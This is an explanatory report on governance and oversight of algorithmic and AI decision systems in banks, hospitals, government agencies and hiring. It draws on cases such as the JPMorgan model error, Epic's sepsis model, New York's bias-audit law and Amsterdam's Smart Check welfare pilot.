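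The validators' work is part of model risk management, which US regulators described in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and ranks them by how much depends on them. It tests each one before use, then compares the model's predictions with what happened. The central idea is "effective challenge", critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A junior validator may have the expertise and independence to find a fault but lack the standing to delay the launch.

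Banks rarely publish validation reports, so most of the public evidence on how well validation works comes from failures. In January 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose in a day, and the estimate fell by about half. One cause was a spreadsheet that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 2 divided by 5, or 40 percent, but the spreadsheet would have given 2 divided by 10, or 20 percent. The model made the trades look safer than they were, though it did not cause the unit's losses of about $6 billion that year.

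A JPMorgan review group independent of the trading unit had approved the model. The bank's own investigation found in 2013 that the reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results that the unit supplied.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with guidance it issued jointly with two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The new guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps validation, the inventory and effective challenge but is looser in several ways.

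Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance. They had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated a lending model would therefore have to argue that this was unsafe in itself.

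The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

The consultancy Management Solutions points out in *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* that the regulators also now put more weight on the quality of a review than on whether the reviewer works in an independent part of the organization. That is reasonable for a bank too small for a separate department, and the JPMorgan case shows that a separate department does not guarantee a good review. But an examiner has to repeat part of a review to judge whether it was rigorous, while checking an organizational chart takes minutes.

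The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's income averaging. An organization that borrows the banks' approach should therefore choose which systems to include in its inventory based on how they can affect people, however simple the calculation.

### Generative AI and agents in banks

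The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The American Banker commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI use in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

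*Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework the OCC issued for its examiners on November 4, suggests basing controls on what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has handed over, rather than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. Under the framework, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

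Examiners can use the OCC's framework to ask who owns a system, what it may do, who can intervene and what would make the bank suspend it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a person who monitors an agent should have the "practical ability to intervene" as well as the authority. The firm also notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. A bank whose agent recommends refusing loans must still obey lending law, but neither OCC document requires it to have the agent independently validated.

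State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, many of them small. In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Small banks may therefore get more practical help from state examiners than from the federal guidance on models.

### When every part passes and the whole discriminates

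Validators usually test one model at a time. The 2026 guidance advises banks to consider aggregate risk too, since models can share data and assumptions. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that considering aggregate risk matters more when several AI agents handle the same application. The three work at Santander's AI lab but do not speak for the bank.

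A lending workflow can fail a fairness test that each of its agents meets. Suppose one agent checks an applicant's identity, a second looks for fraud and a third assesses whether she can afford the loan. Each approves 90 percent of applicants with a long credit history and 80 percent of those with a short one, such as young people and recent immigrants. A common rule of thumb is that one group's approval rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. Each agent meets it, because 80 is 89 percent of 90. But an applicant needs all three approvals. If the checks are independent within each group, 73 percent of the first group and 51 percent of the second get a loan, and the ratio falls to 70 percent.

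But if the same people fail every check, the combined rates stay at 90 and 80 percent. The bank can't tell from three separate validation reports which of these is happening, so somebody has to count the final outcomes.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove their point with a different example, in which each agent scores applicants cautiously:

score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty

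Here *λ* sets how heavily the agent penalizes uncertainty, and the agent is more uncertain about people with short credit histories. Suppose true creditworthiness is normally distributed among people with long histories and among people with short ones, with a mean of 650 points and a standard deviation of 50 in both groups. The agent subtracts 10 points from people with long histories and 40 from people with short ones, then approves anyone left with at least 620. It approves 66 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second, yet it would pass a check that applicants with equal adjusted scores get equal decisions.

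A single model with the same penalty would produce the same gap, so this example is less about multiple agents than it first appears. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that strategic interaction between agents is only one of several reasons why passing local checks can conceal a bad overall result.

They propose monitoring all the agents together and automatically reducing the agents' authority when results depart from what the bank expected. One of their measures is an index that equals 1 when observed behavior matches expectations and falls towards 0 as the two diverge. The alarm threshold must be very close to 1, because the index would still be about 0.96 if the bank expected to approve 73 percent of an applicant group and approved only 51 percent. The index would also stay at 1 if behavior matched expectations that were themselves discriminatory, so the bank must also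 compare approval rates directly.

The evidence so far comes from two simulations, and the proposal does not claim to work in a real bank. It lists results that would count against it, such as overall violations that last as long as before, or a system that keeps halting legitimate work.

### Hospital committees and safety officers

Hospitals often give decisions about AI tools to a committee of clinicians, IT staff, data specialists and lawyers. The committee has the most power before a purchase, when a tool is easiest to refuse. A Stanford team reported in 2024 that two of the six proposed AI tools it had assessed had moved on to planning and implementation. A committee that meets monthly can't quickly stop a tool that doctors already rely on.

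Good committees ask for local validation, a test on the hospital's own patients. University of Michigan researchers showed why in 2021 when they tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, on 38,455 hospital stays. When a patient who developed sepsis was paired with one who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 percent in Epic's own figures. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but only a third of the 2,552 with sepsis. About seven out of eight flagged patients did not have it. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before use. Tuning the alert level would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it wouldn't improve how the model ranks patients.

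The same test is less precise at a small hospital. If the hospital sees 50 sepsis cases a year and the model flags 17, the 95 percent interval for the share the model catches runs from about 22 to 48 percent. That may be enough to reject a vendor's claim of 80 percent, but the data take a year to collect. Small hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their cases.

Surveys suggest hospitals' testing of predictive models depends partly on resources. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had tested for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models.

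In the US health department's more encouraging figures for 2024, also published in 2025, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. But these were mostly better-resourced hospitals, since 86 percent of hospitals in larger systems used such AI, compared with 37 percent of independent ones. The answers are also self-reported, and a hospital that checked one model once could give the same answer as one that checks every model weekly.

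In England, a national standard, DCB0160, requires health organizations to appoint a clinical safety officer when they introduce health software. The officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, oversees a hazard log and must approve the written case that the software is safe to use. This gives one named person a clear reason to refuse approval, and that person can recognize a clinical danger that an IT manager would miss. However, the officer works for the organization that wants the software, and a hazard log organized around accidents may not capture a model that consistently serves one group of patients slightly worse.

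### Patterns in 20 deployed systems

Approval before launch and review of individual cases are separate safeguards, and a system can have one without the other. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle et al., 2025) describes a mental health triage tool that gives users forms to fill in and prepares a report for clinicians. A project board, a clinical and operational design authority, a technical designer and a group of people with lived experience all had to approve the tool, and designated safety officers were also involved. Yet no one can change the tool's output before it goes out.

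The tool is one of 20 deployed AI systems in Fabric, a public repository that the researchers built from interviews with people who develop or run such systems. They sorted the systems by what a person can do about the final output.

| Human role | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None at the final step | 4 | Software films a person over 65 doing exercises and writes a risk report |
| Decides only the cases the AI passes on | 4 | An insurer's system denies simple claims by itself when its confidence is high |
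| Accepts or rejects the output | 5 | Credit officers review a recommendation, and the number of officers depends partly on the size of the loan |
| Uses the output in a larger piece of work | 7 | A radiologist writes the report on a scan that AI has flagged as urgent |

The benefits office plans to reserve people's time for refusals, while the insurer does the reverse. The insurer's customers can appeal an automatic denial only after it has taken effect.

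All four systems in the first row were subject to legal regulation, the strictest kind of institutional control in the repository. Twenty cases are too few to show whether regulation makes organizations comfortable with removing the reviewer or whether these four systems just happen to be in regulated fields.

Some practitioners realized only partway through their interviews that their system contained several models. In the exercise tool, a physiotherapist checks the animation that the first model makes from the video, but nobody checks the second model, which writes the report. A committee that approved the tool as a whole might never have asked about the second model. Drawing the workflow with the people who run it, as the researchers did, is an easy way to find such gaps.

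Either the chief technology officer or the chief risk officer usually had authority over AI. In banking terms, the technology officer resembles a business owner and the risk officer an independent check, so the kind of oversight may differ greatly between two organizations that both report having "executive oversight". Most interviewees could not name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, and those who had bought systems from vendors had less control over how the systems worked.

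Jorgensen and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and could not verify the participants' accounts. They also did not measure whether any of the arrangements prevented errors.

### Chief AI officers in US agencies

The US government uses a more centralized structure. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to have a chief AI officer and to identify their "high-impact" AI systems. The output of these systems is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

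An agency that uses a high-impact system must follow minimum practices. It must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also collect feedback from users and the public and let affected people appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any high-impact system that lacks these safeguards.

The chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must review waivers every year and report them to OMB.

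An agency's chief AI officer has considerable power to stop a system, but also a reason not to use that power. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and gives them the task of promoting AI as well as managing its risks. In a bank, that would combine the first and second lines of defense in one job. A council of chief AI officers coordinates policy across agencies, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*, but this coordination is not an independent check on an individual agency's waivers.

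Agencies also publish inventories of their AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. The 2025 inventories list more than 3,000 uses across the government. An entry shows how an agency classified a system and sometimes why, but not how often the system is wrong or whether reviewers catch its errors.

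### The dispute over Homeland Security

The inventories are still useful because outsiders can challenge the classifications. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of avoiding the safeguards by pointing to human review. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal organization that often challenges the Trump administration in court.

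The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact. DHS concluded that several of its tools in these categories were not, because staff did not fully rely on the output when making decisions or taking action. One of these tools is a network of surveillance towers near the border. Software detects people, vehicles and animals in the towers' images, estimates whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. In its inventory, which Froude quotes, DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it has learned to recognize. On this view, the software works like a motion sensor, and the agents make all the decisions that affect anyone.

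Froude replies that once people have seen an AI output, it influences what they do even when they believe they are judging independently. Research on anchoring supports this, but under the memorandum the classification depends on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, and an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. A search engine could be classified as high-impact if any influence were enough.

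Froude's argument about the towers themselves is stronger. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. The software is plausibly a principal basis for sending agents, while an arrest depends on what the agents find. Her argument therefore depends on whether sending armed agents to someone already has a significant effect on that person's rights or safety. She thinks it does, and that seems right for a migrant who may be fleeing persecution.

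DHS could support its case by publishing how many dispatches begin with an alert, how often agents look at the image and decide not to go, and how often they find something other than what the software reported. A high response rate alone would prove little, for the same reason that a high agreement rate would.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the structure, because the agency that wants to use a system also makes the classification that decides whether the safeguards apply. If the agency concludes that having a human reviewer keeps the system off the high-impact list, it no longer has to test whether human review works. Colorado's draft rules, described earlier, avoid this by putting the burden of proof on the organization. A simpler remedy would be to have someone outside the program approve every decision to take a system off the list.

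### What certification establishes

Some organizations seek outside certification of their governance structures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organization controls its AI. The organization chooses which activities the certificate will cover, assesses their risks and impacts, selects controls, audits itself and has senior management review the results. A certification body then checks that the system is in place and operating, normally with a yearly visit and full recertification every three years.

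A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for AI and that the organization has a procedure for correcting problems. It does not show that any particular model is accurate or fair, or that reviewers catch its errors. The standard requires an organization to measure performance but lets it choose what to measure. The benefits office could track agreement rates and system downtime, discuss them at every management review, and earn a certificate even if its caseworkers caught only 10 percent of the model's errors.

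If the office's vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for developing software, the certificate doesn't cover how the office uses the recommendations. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the vendor excluded. Certification also doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the EU's AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

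### Choosing a structure

Independent validation and auditing cost a small organization more relative to its size. Hiring one full-time validator and one internal auditor would add two people to the benefits office's 20 caseworkers, an increase of 10 percent. A bank with 2,000 lending staff could hire ten validators and increase that number by only half a percent. Two small offices that use the same vendor could each have an analyst test the other's system, since neither analyst would have targets to meet in the other office.

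| Structure | Who can stop the system | When it suits a small organization | When it suits a large organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines | A risk function separate from the business | It can share a validator with others, so that nobody checks her own work | It has many models, and validators run their own tests and can delay a launch |
| Committee with local testing | The committee before purchase, and a named member afterwards | It buys few systems and can pool test cases with similar organizations | Each approved system has an owner who monitors it between meetings |
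| Safety officer | One qualified professional | She has protected time and can go directly to the director | Each department has one, and somebody compares hazards across departments |
| Chief AI officer | The officer, through classifications and waivers | A manager who doesn't depend on the system can do the job part-time | Somebody who is not responsible for promoting AI approves waivers and exemptions |
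| Monitoring of linked systems | Whoever can restrict all the agents at once | One analyst can count final outcomes for each group | Agents from several departments handle parts of the same case |
| Certified management system | Whoever the organization has already given that power | It has few procedures, or a customer requires a certificate | The certificate covers the decision workflow, and managers review measured error rates |

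## Oversight from outside the organization

The Department of Homeland Security could keep its surveillance towers off the high-impact list because it classified them itself. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they first have to find out that a system exists and get access to it. Even then, the organization may be free to ignore their findings.

### National audit offices

A national audit office checks how the government spends money and runs its programs, and reports to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit chooses its own subjects, so it doesn't have to wait for a complaint, and Dutch law gives it access to central government's records. It can't order an agency to fix an algorithm or stop using it.

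In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit drew up basic requirements for government algorithms, because the government had none. It then tested nine algorithms and reported in 2022 that only three met all the requirements. Of those three, one helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one checks benefit payments.

The other six had various faults. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photos but could not independently verify the results, so it might never know if the software rejected more photos of people with dark skin. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on who was responsible for what. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. Six of the nine organizations didn't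 know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

These are weaknesses in control, and the audit doesn't show how many people received a wrong decision because of them. The state secretary for digitization promised to work with the agencies on the problems. The Court called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. The Court could only urge the responsible minister to press the two agencies.

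The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2024 survey, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, was much broader but less thorough. In it, 70 government organizations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had used. For 35 percent of the systems in use, the organizations did not know whether the system worked as expected, and they had not assessed the risks of more than half of all the systems. They also seemed unsure what made a system worth keeping, since by their own account 58 percent of the systems they had abandoned had worked as well as expected or better.

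The organizations classified most of their systems as minimal risk. This may often be right, since about two-thirds mainly support internal work such as transcribing speech. But minimal-risk systems have to meet fewer requirements, so the Court concluded that organizations have an incentive to choose that label. Its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, called for some form of outside control over these classifications.

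The survey has the same weakness because it relied on what organizations reported. It could have missed tools like OXREC, which the 2022 audit didn't cover either. Detailed audits can't cover everything, since the Court would need 48 more audits of nine algorithms each to get through a list of 433.

### Public registers

A register lets anyone look up which algorithms the government uses, but it has no effect unless somebody reads an entry and acts on it. Readers see only what the organization chose to publish, and neither the Dutch nor the British register gives them any power over the system.

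Only 5 percent of the 433 systems in the Dutch survey, or about 22, were listed in the country's Algorithm Register. Organizations had no general legal duty to register them at the time, and many of the missing systems were experiments or internal tools. The figure is still low, considering that about a third of the systems did more than support internal work.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool, its purpose, its data and the role of human reviewers. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In 2024, the government made it mandatory for central departments through policy rather than law. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, so the mandate evidently didn't produce many in its first year. Nobody had an independent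 count of the tools that should have been recorded, so the British figure can't be turned into a percentage and compared with the Dutch one.

There don't seem to be any published cases in which someone overturned a decision using an entry in either register. This isn't surprising, because an entry describes a system and a claimant needs to know about her own case. The Dutch Algorithm Register has an entry for Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications. It explains that the model used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not, and that an employee then checked the result. An applicant who read this would know that a model had labeled her application, but she would have to request her own file to challenge the label.

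She or her lawyer can still learn from an entry that there is something to request. Few people search a government register after losing their income, so a decision letter that named the system and linked to its entry would be a better way to inform people affected.

### New York's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers may use certain hiring and promotion software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

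The central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law doesn't require the ratio to reach 0.8, the rule of thumb described earlier. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, though it could still face claims under other discrimination laws.

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much discretion people keep. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether they meet this test.

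The test for whether an employer needs an audit is based on the weight the employer assigns to the tool, which can be very different from the tool's influence. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight, and the interview and the résumé 30 percent each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit. But if the second employer's interviewers rate nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the tool's scores range from 1 to 10, the tool will largely determine who gets the job. Interviewers who have seen the score may also anchor their ratings on it.

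For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, or about 5 and 3 percent. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that their tools fall outside the law, and others may have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer owed one.

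Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case based on a bad audit could cost much more. The published results are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96 percent of the impact ratios in Wright's sample were above 0.8.

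Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audits, partly because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could see whether the results had improved.

Many of the audits also had missing data, which can hide a problem. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 30 applicants didn't state their sex, and none of them advance. If all 30 were women, the true ratio is 0.69.

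The required measure can mislead even when the data are complete. For tools that score candidates, audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of 500 men and half of 500 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The audits also don't test whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

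### How the city enforced the law

New York State's comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

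All 32 companies had published audits, because the department took their names from lists compiled by researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore didn't cover employers that had published nothing, where the more serious violations are likely to be.

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a good hotline would have limited effect, because candidates usually learn about a tool from the notice, and an employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't send one.

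The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for violations, so the lack of evidence means little. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to take the steps most likely to reach employers that stay silent, which were studying why so few people complain, creating a process for finding violations without a complaint, and fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found.

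According to *Null Compliance*, the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller found that it could do so and rarely did. The department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so priorities may be a bigger obstacle than the law. WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement. The commissioner who took over in 2026 has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

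### Evaluations with worker representatives

Couriers and drivers who get their work through an app deal with its software every day and can compare experiences, so they are better placed to spot patterns than job candidates, who see a hiring tool once, if at all. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives these workers' representatives a formal role in checking the software.

At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by automated systems affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment. It must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may include changing the system or ending its use. A person must make any decision to suspend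 or close an account.

Because the duty covers decisions that software only supports, a platform can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer, as a New York employer can. Few unions employ anyone who can examine a dispatch algorithm, but representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay the expert's reasonable costs. Representatives can't order a change, but data protection authorities can fine a platform that neglects these duties.

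The platform still runs the evaluation and holds the data. Suppose couriers suspect that the app offers fewer orders to people who refuse late shifts. Average earnings won't show whether they are right, because couriers who refuse late shifts also work fewer hours. The representatives would need the number of offers per hour online for couriers who refuse late shifts and for those who don't, at the same times of day. They will get useful answers only if they can influence the questions before the platform chooses which figures to provide. Many self-employed couriers, however, have no representatives.

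All of this depends on national law, since a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to adopt the necessary rules. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and reported that about half of the other 24 were debating legislation. In the end, four states met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

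The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the European Commission urged the other member states to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". *A window of opportunity at risk* suggests that the debate in Germany has narrowed to the legal status of platform workers, which leaves less attention for the rules on algorithms. It will take years to learn whether the evaluations find anything, because a platform that counts from the deadline might not finish its first one until December 2028. Until then, workers in most countries have to rely on data protection law, which the Dutch authority used to fine Uber.

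### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An unusual number of outsiders examined Smart Check before and after it failed. In its first test, the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. It seemed fair after developers reweighted the data, but then showed the opposite bias in a live pilot in 2023.

The city had good reasons to want a better process. Under the existing one, caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city expected the model to flag fewer people, find more errors, spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

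The city put extensive safeguards in place. It chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. During the pilot, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model.

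The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Staff presented the project to the group in late 2021, and members' objections led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022, the group advised the city to stop the project. It argued that running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

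Accounts of the pilot conflict. A summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists, who obtained the model and pilot data through a public records request, report more flags, no better accuracy and the renewed bias. More flags with the same success rate would mean more false positives, so the two accounts can't both be right about the same comparison. The journalists' account seems more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on the underlying data. They also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, and the city hadn't run a test for that group.

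Project staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, after about 1,600 applications, because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. City councillors backed him in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether Amsterdam should have started

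One reading is that governance worked. The city decided in advance what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people, measured the results and ended the pilot when they were bad. The Australian government kept Robodebt going for three years after its faults were public. Paul de Koning, who managed the city's pilot, stresses that the city set out to learn whether the model would work and was prepared to find that it didn't.

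Critics reply that the city should never have gone as far as a pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, accepts that it used every recommended safeguard but still calls the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He objects to judging people by predictions based on others' past behavior. He also argues that correcting bias for one group can leave bias in place for smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighborhoods.

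Arithmetic supports his second point. Five yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a woman, a migrant or a parent, produce 32 possible combinations. If the 1,600 applications in the pilot were spread evenly, each combination would have only 50, enough to detect only a very large difference in wrongful flags. A larger pilot would measure the bias better but also expose more people to it.

The Participation Council's argument from the 3 percent figure is weaker than it looks because the figure covers only fraud. The model was also used to find honest mistakes, which can put people in debt if nobody finds them early. But by the journalists' account, the council's worry that the benefits would not justify the intrusion proved correct.

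While developing Smart Check, the city tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to the caseworkers' old process when it dropped the model. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. This is a fair criticism of what the city did next, but it doesn't justify building the model, because the city could have tested its caseworkers without one.

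Overall, the evidence supports the first view of how Amsterdam ran the trial and the second view of how it decided to hold it. The people most likely to be investigated had explained their objections a year before the pilot, but they could only advise. The elected council could have weighed those objections against the expected benefits, as Green's proposal for democratic approval would require, and it might still have agreed to a trial. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker told the journalists that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

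The decision to stop depended heavily on one politician. Another alderman might have given the staff their 12 months, and the Participation Council could not have prevented it. The city discontinued that council in 2024.

### Detection, enforcement and coverage

| Structure | What starts the scrutiny | What outsiders can see | What they can order | What they have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Its own choice | Government records | Nothing | Six of nine Dutch algorithms fell short |
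| Public register | A reader who notices an entry | What the organization publishes | Nothing | No known reversal of a decision |
| New York's audit law | An annual deadline or a complaint | A summary, or more if the city investigates | The city can impose fines | One violation according to the city, at least 17 potential ones according to the state |
| Worker representatives | An evaluation at least every two years | The platform's results, with an expert's help | Nothing, but regulators can impose fines | Too early to know |
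| Participation council | A request from the city, or its own initiative | Presentations and answers from staff | Nothing | Variables that could discriminate, which Amsterdam removed |
| Journalists | Their own choice | Whatever they can obtain | Nothing | Bias that Amsterdam had not tested for |

Outsiders found the most when they chose what to examine and looked at more than a published summary, as the Court of Audit, the New York comptroller and the journalists did. But outsiders reach few systems, and journalists in particular tend to pick those that already look suspicious, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common faults are.

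None of the three can order a change, although publicity sometimes has the same effect. Rotterdam suspended its welfare-fraud model after an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, but the Dutch police faced no sanction for their reply to the Court. A power to fine achieves little if nobody looks for violations. An employer in New York that estimates a 1 percent chance of getting caught each year faces an expected fine of less than $5,500, even at the theoretical maximum.

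Outside oversight is less complete because organizations often decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. Dutch agencies classify their own systems, and New York City employers judge how much their recruiters rely on a score. The city's oversight of its own tools has a similar weakness. A state audit described by City & State (2026) found that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use.

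Random checks of these classifications would be a fairly cheap remedy. An audit office could pick 30 systems that agencies call minimal risk and read enough of each file to see whether the label is right. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, and the office could recognize a wrong label, it would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. It could then refer those cases to a regulator that can impose fines. The sample should also include systems that agencies left off their lists, which the auditors could find through purchasing records.
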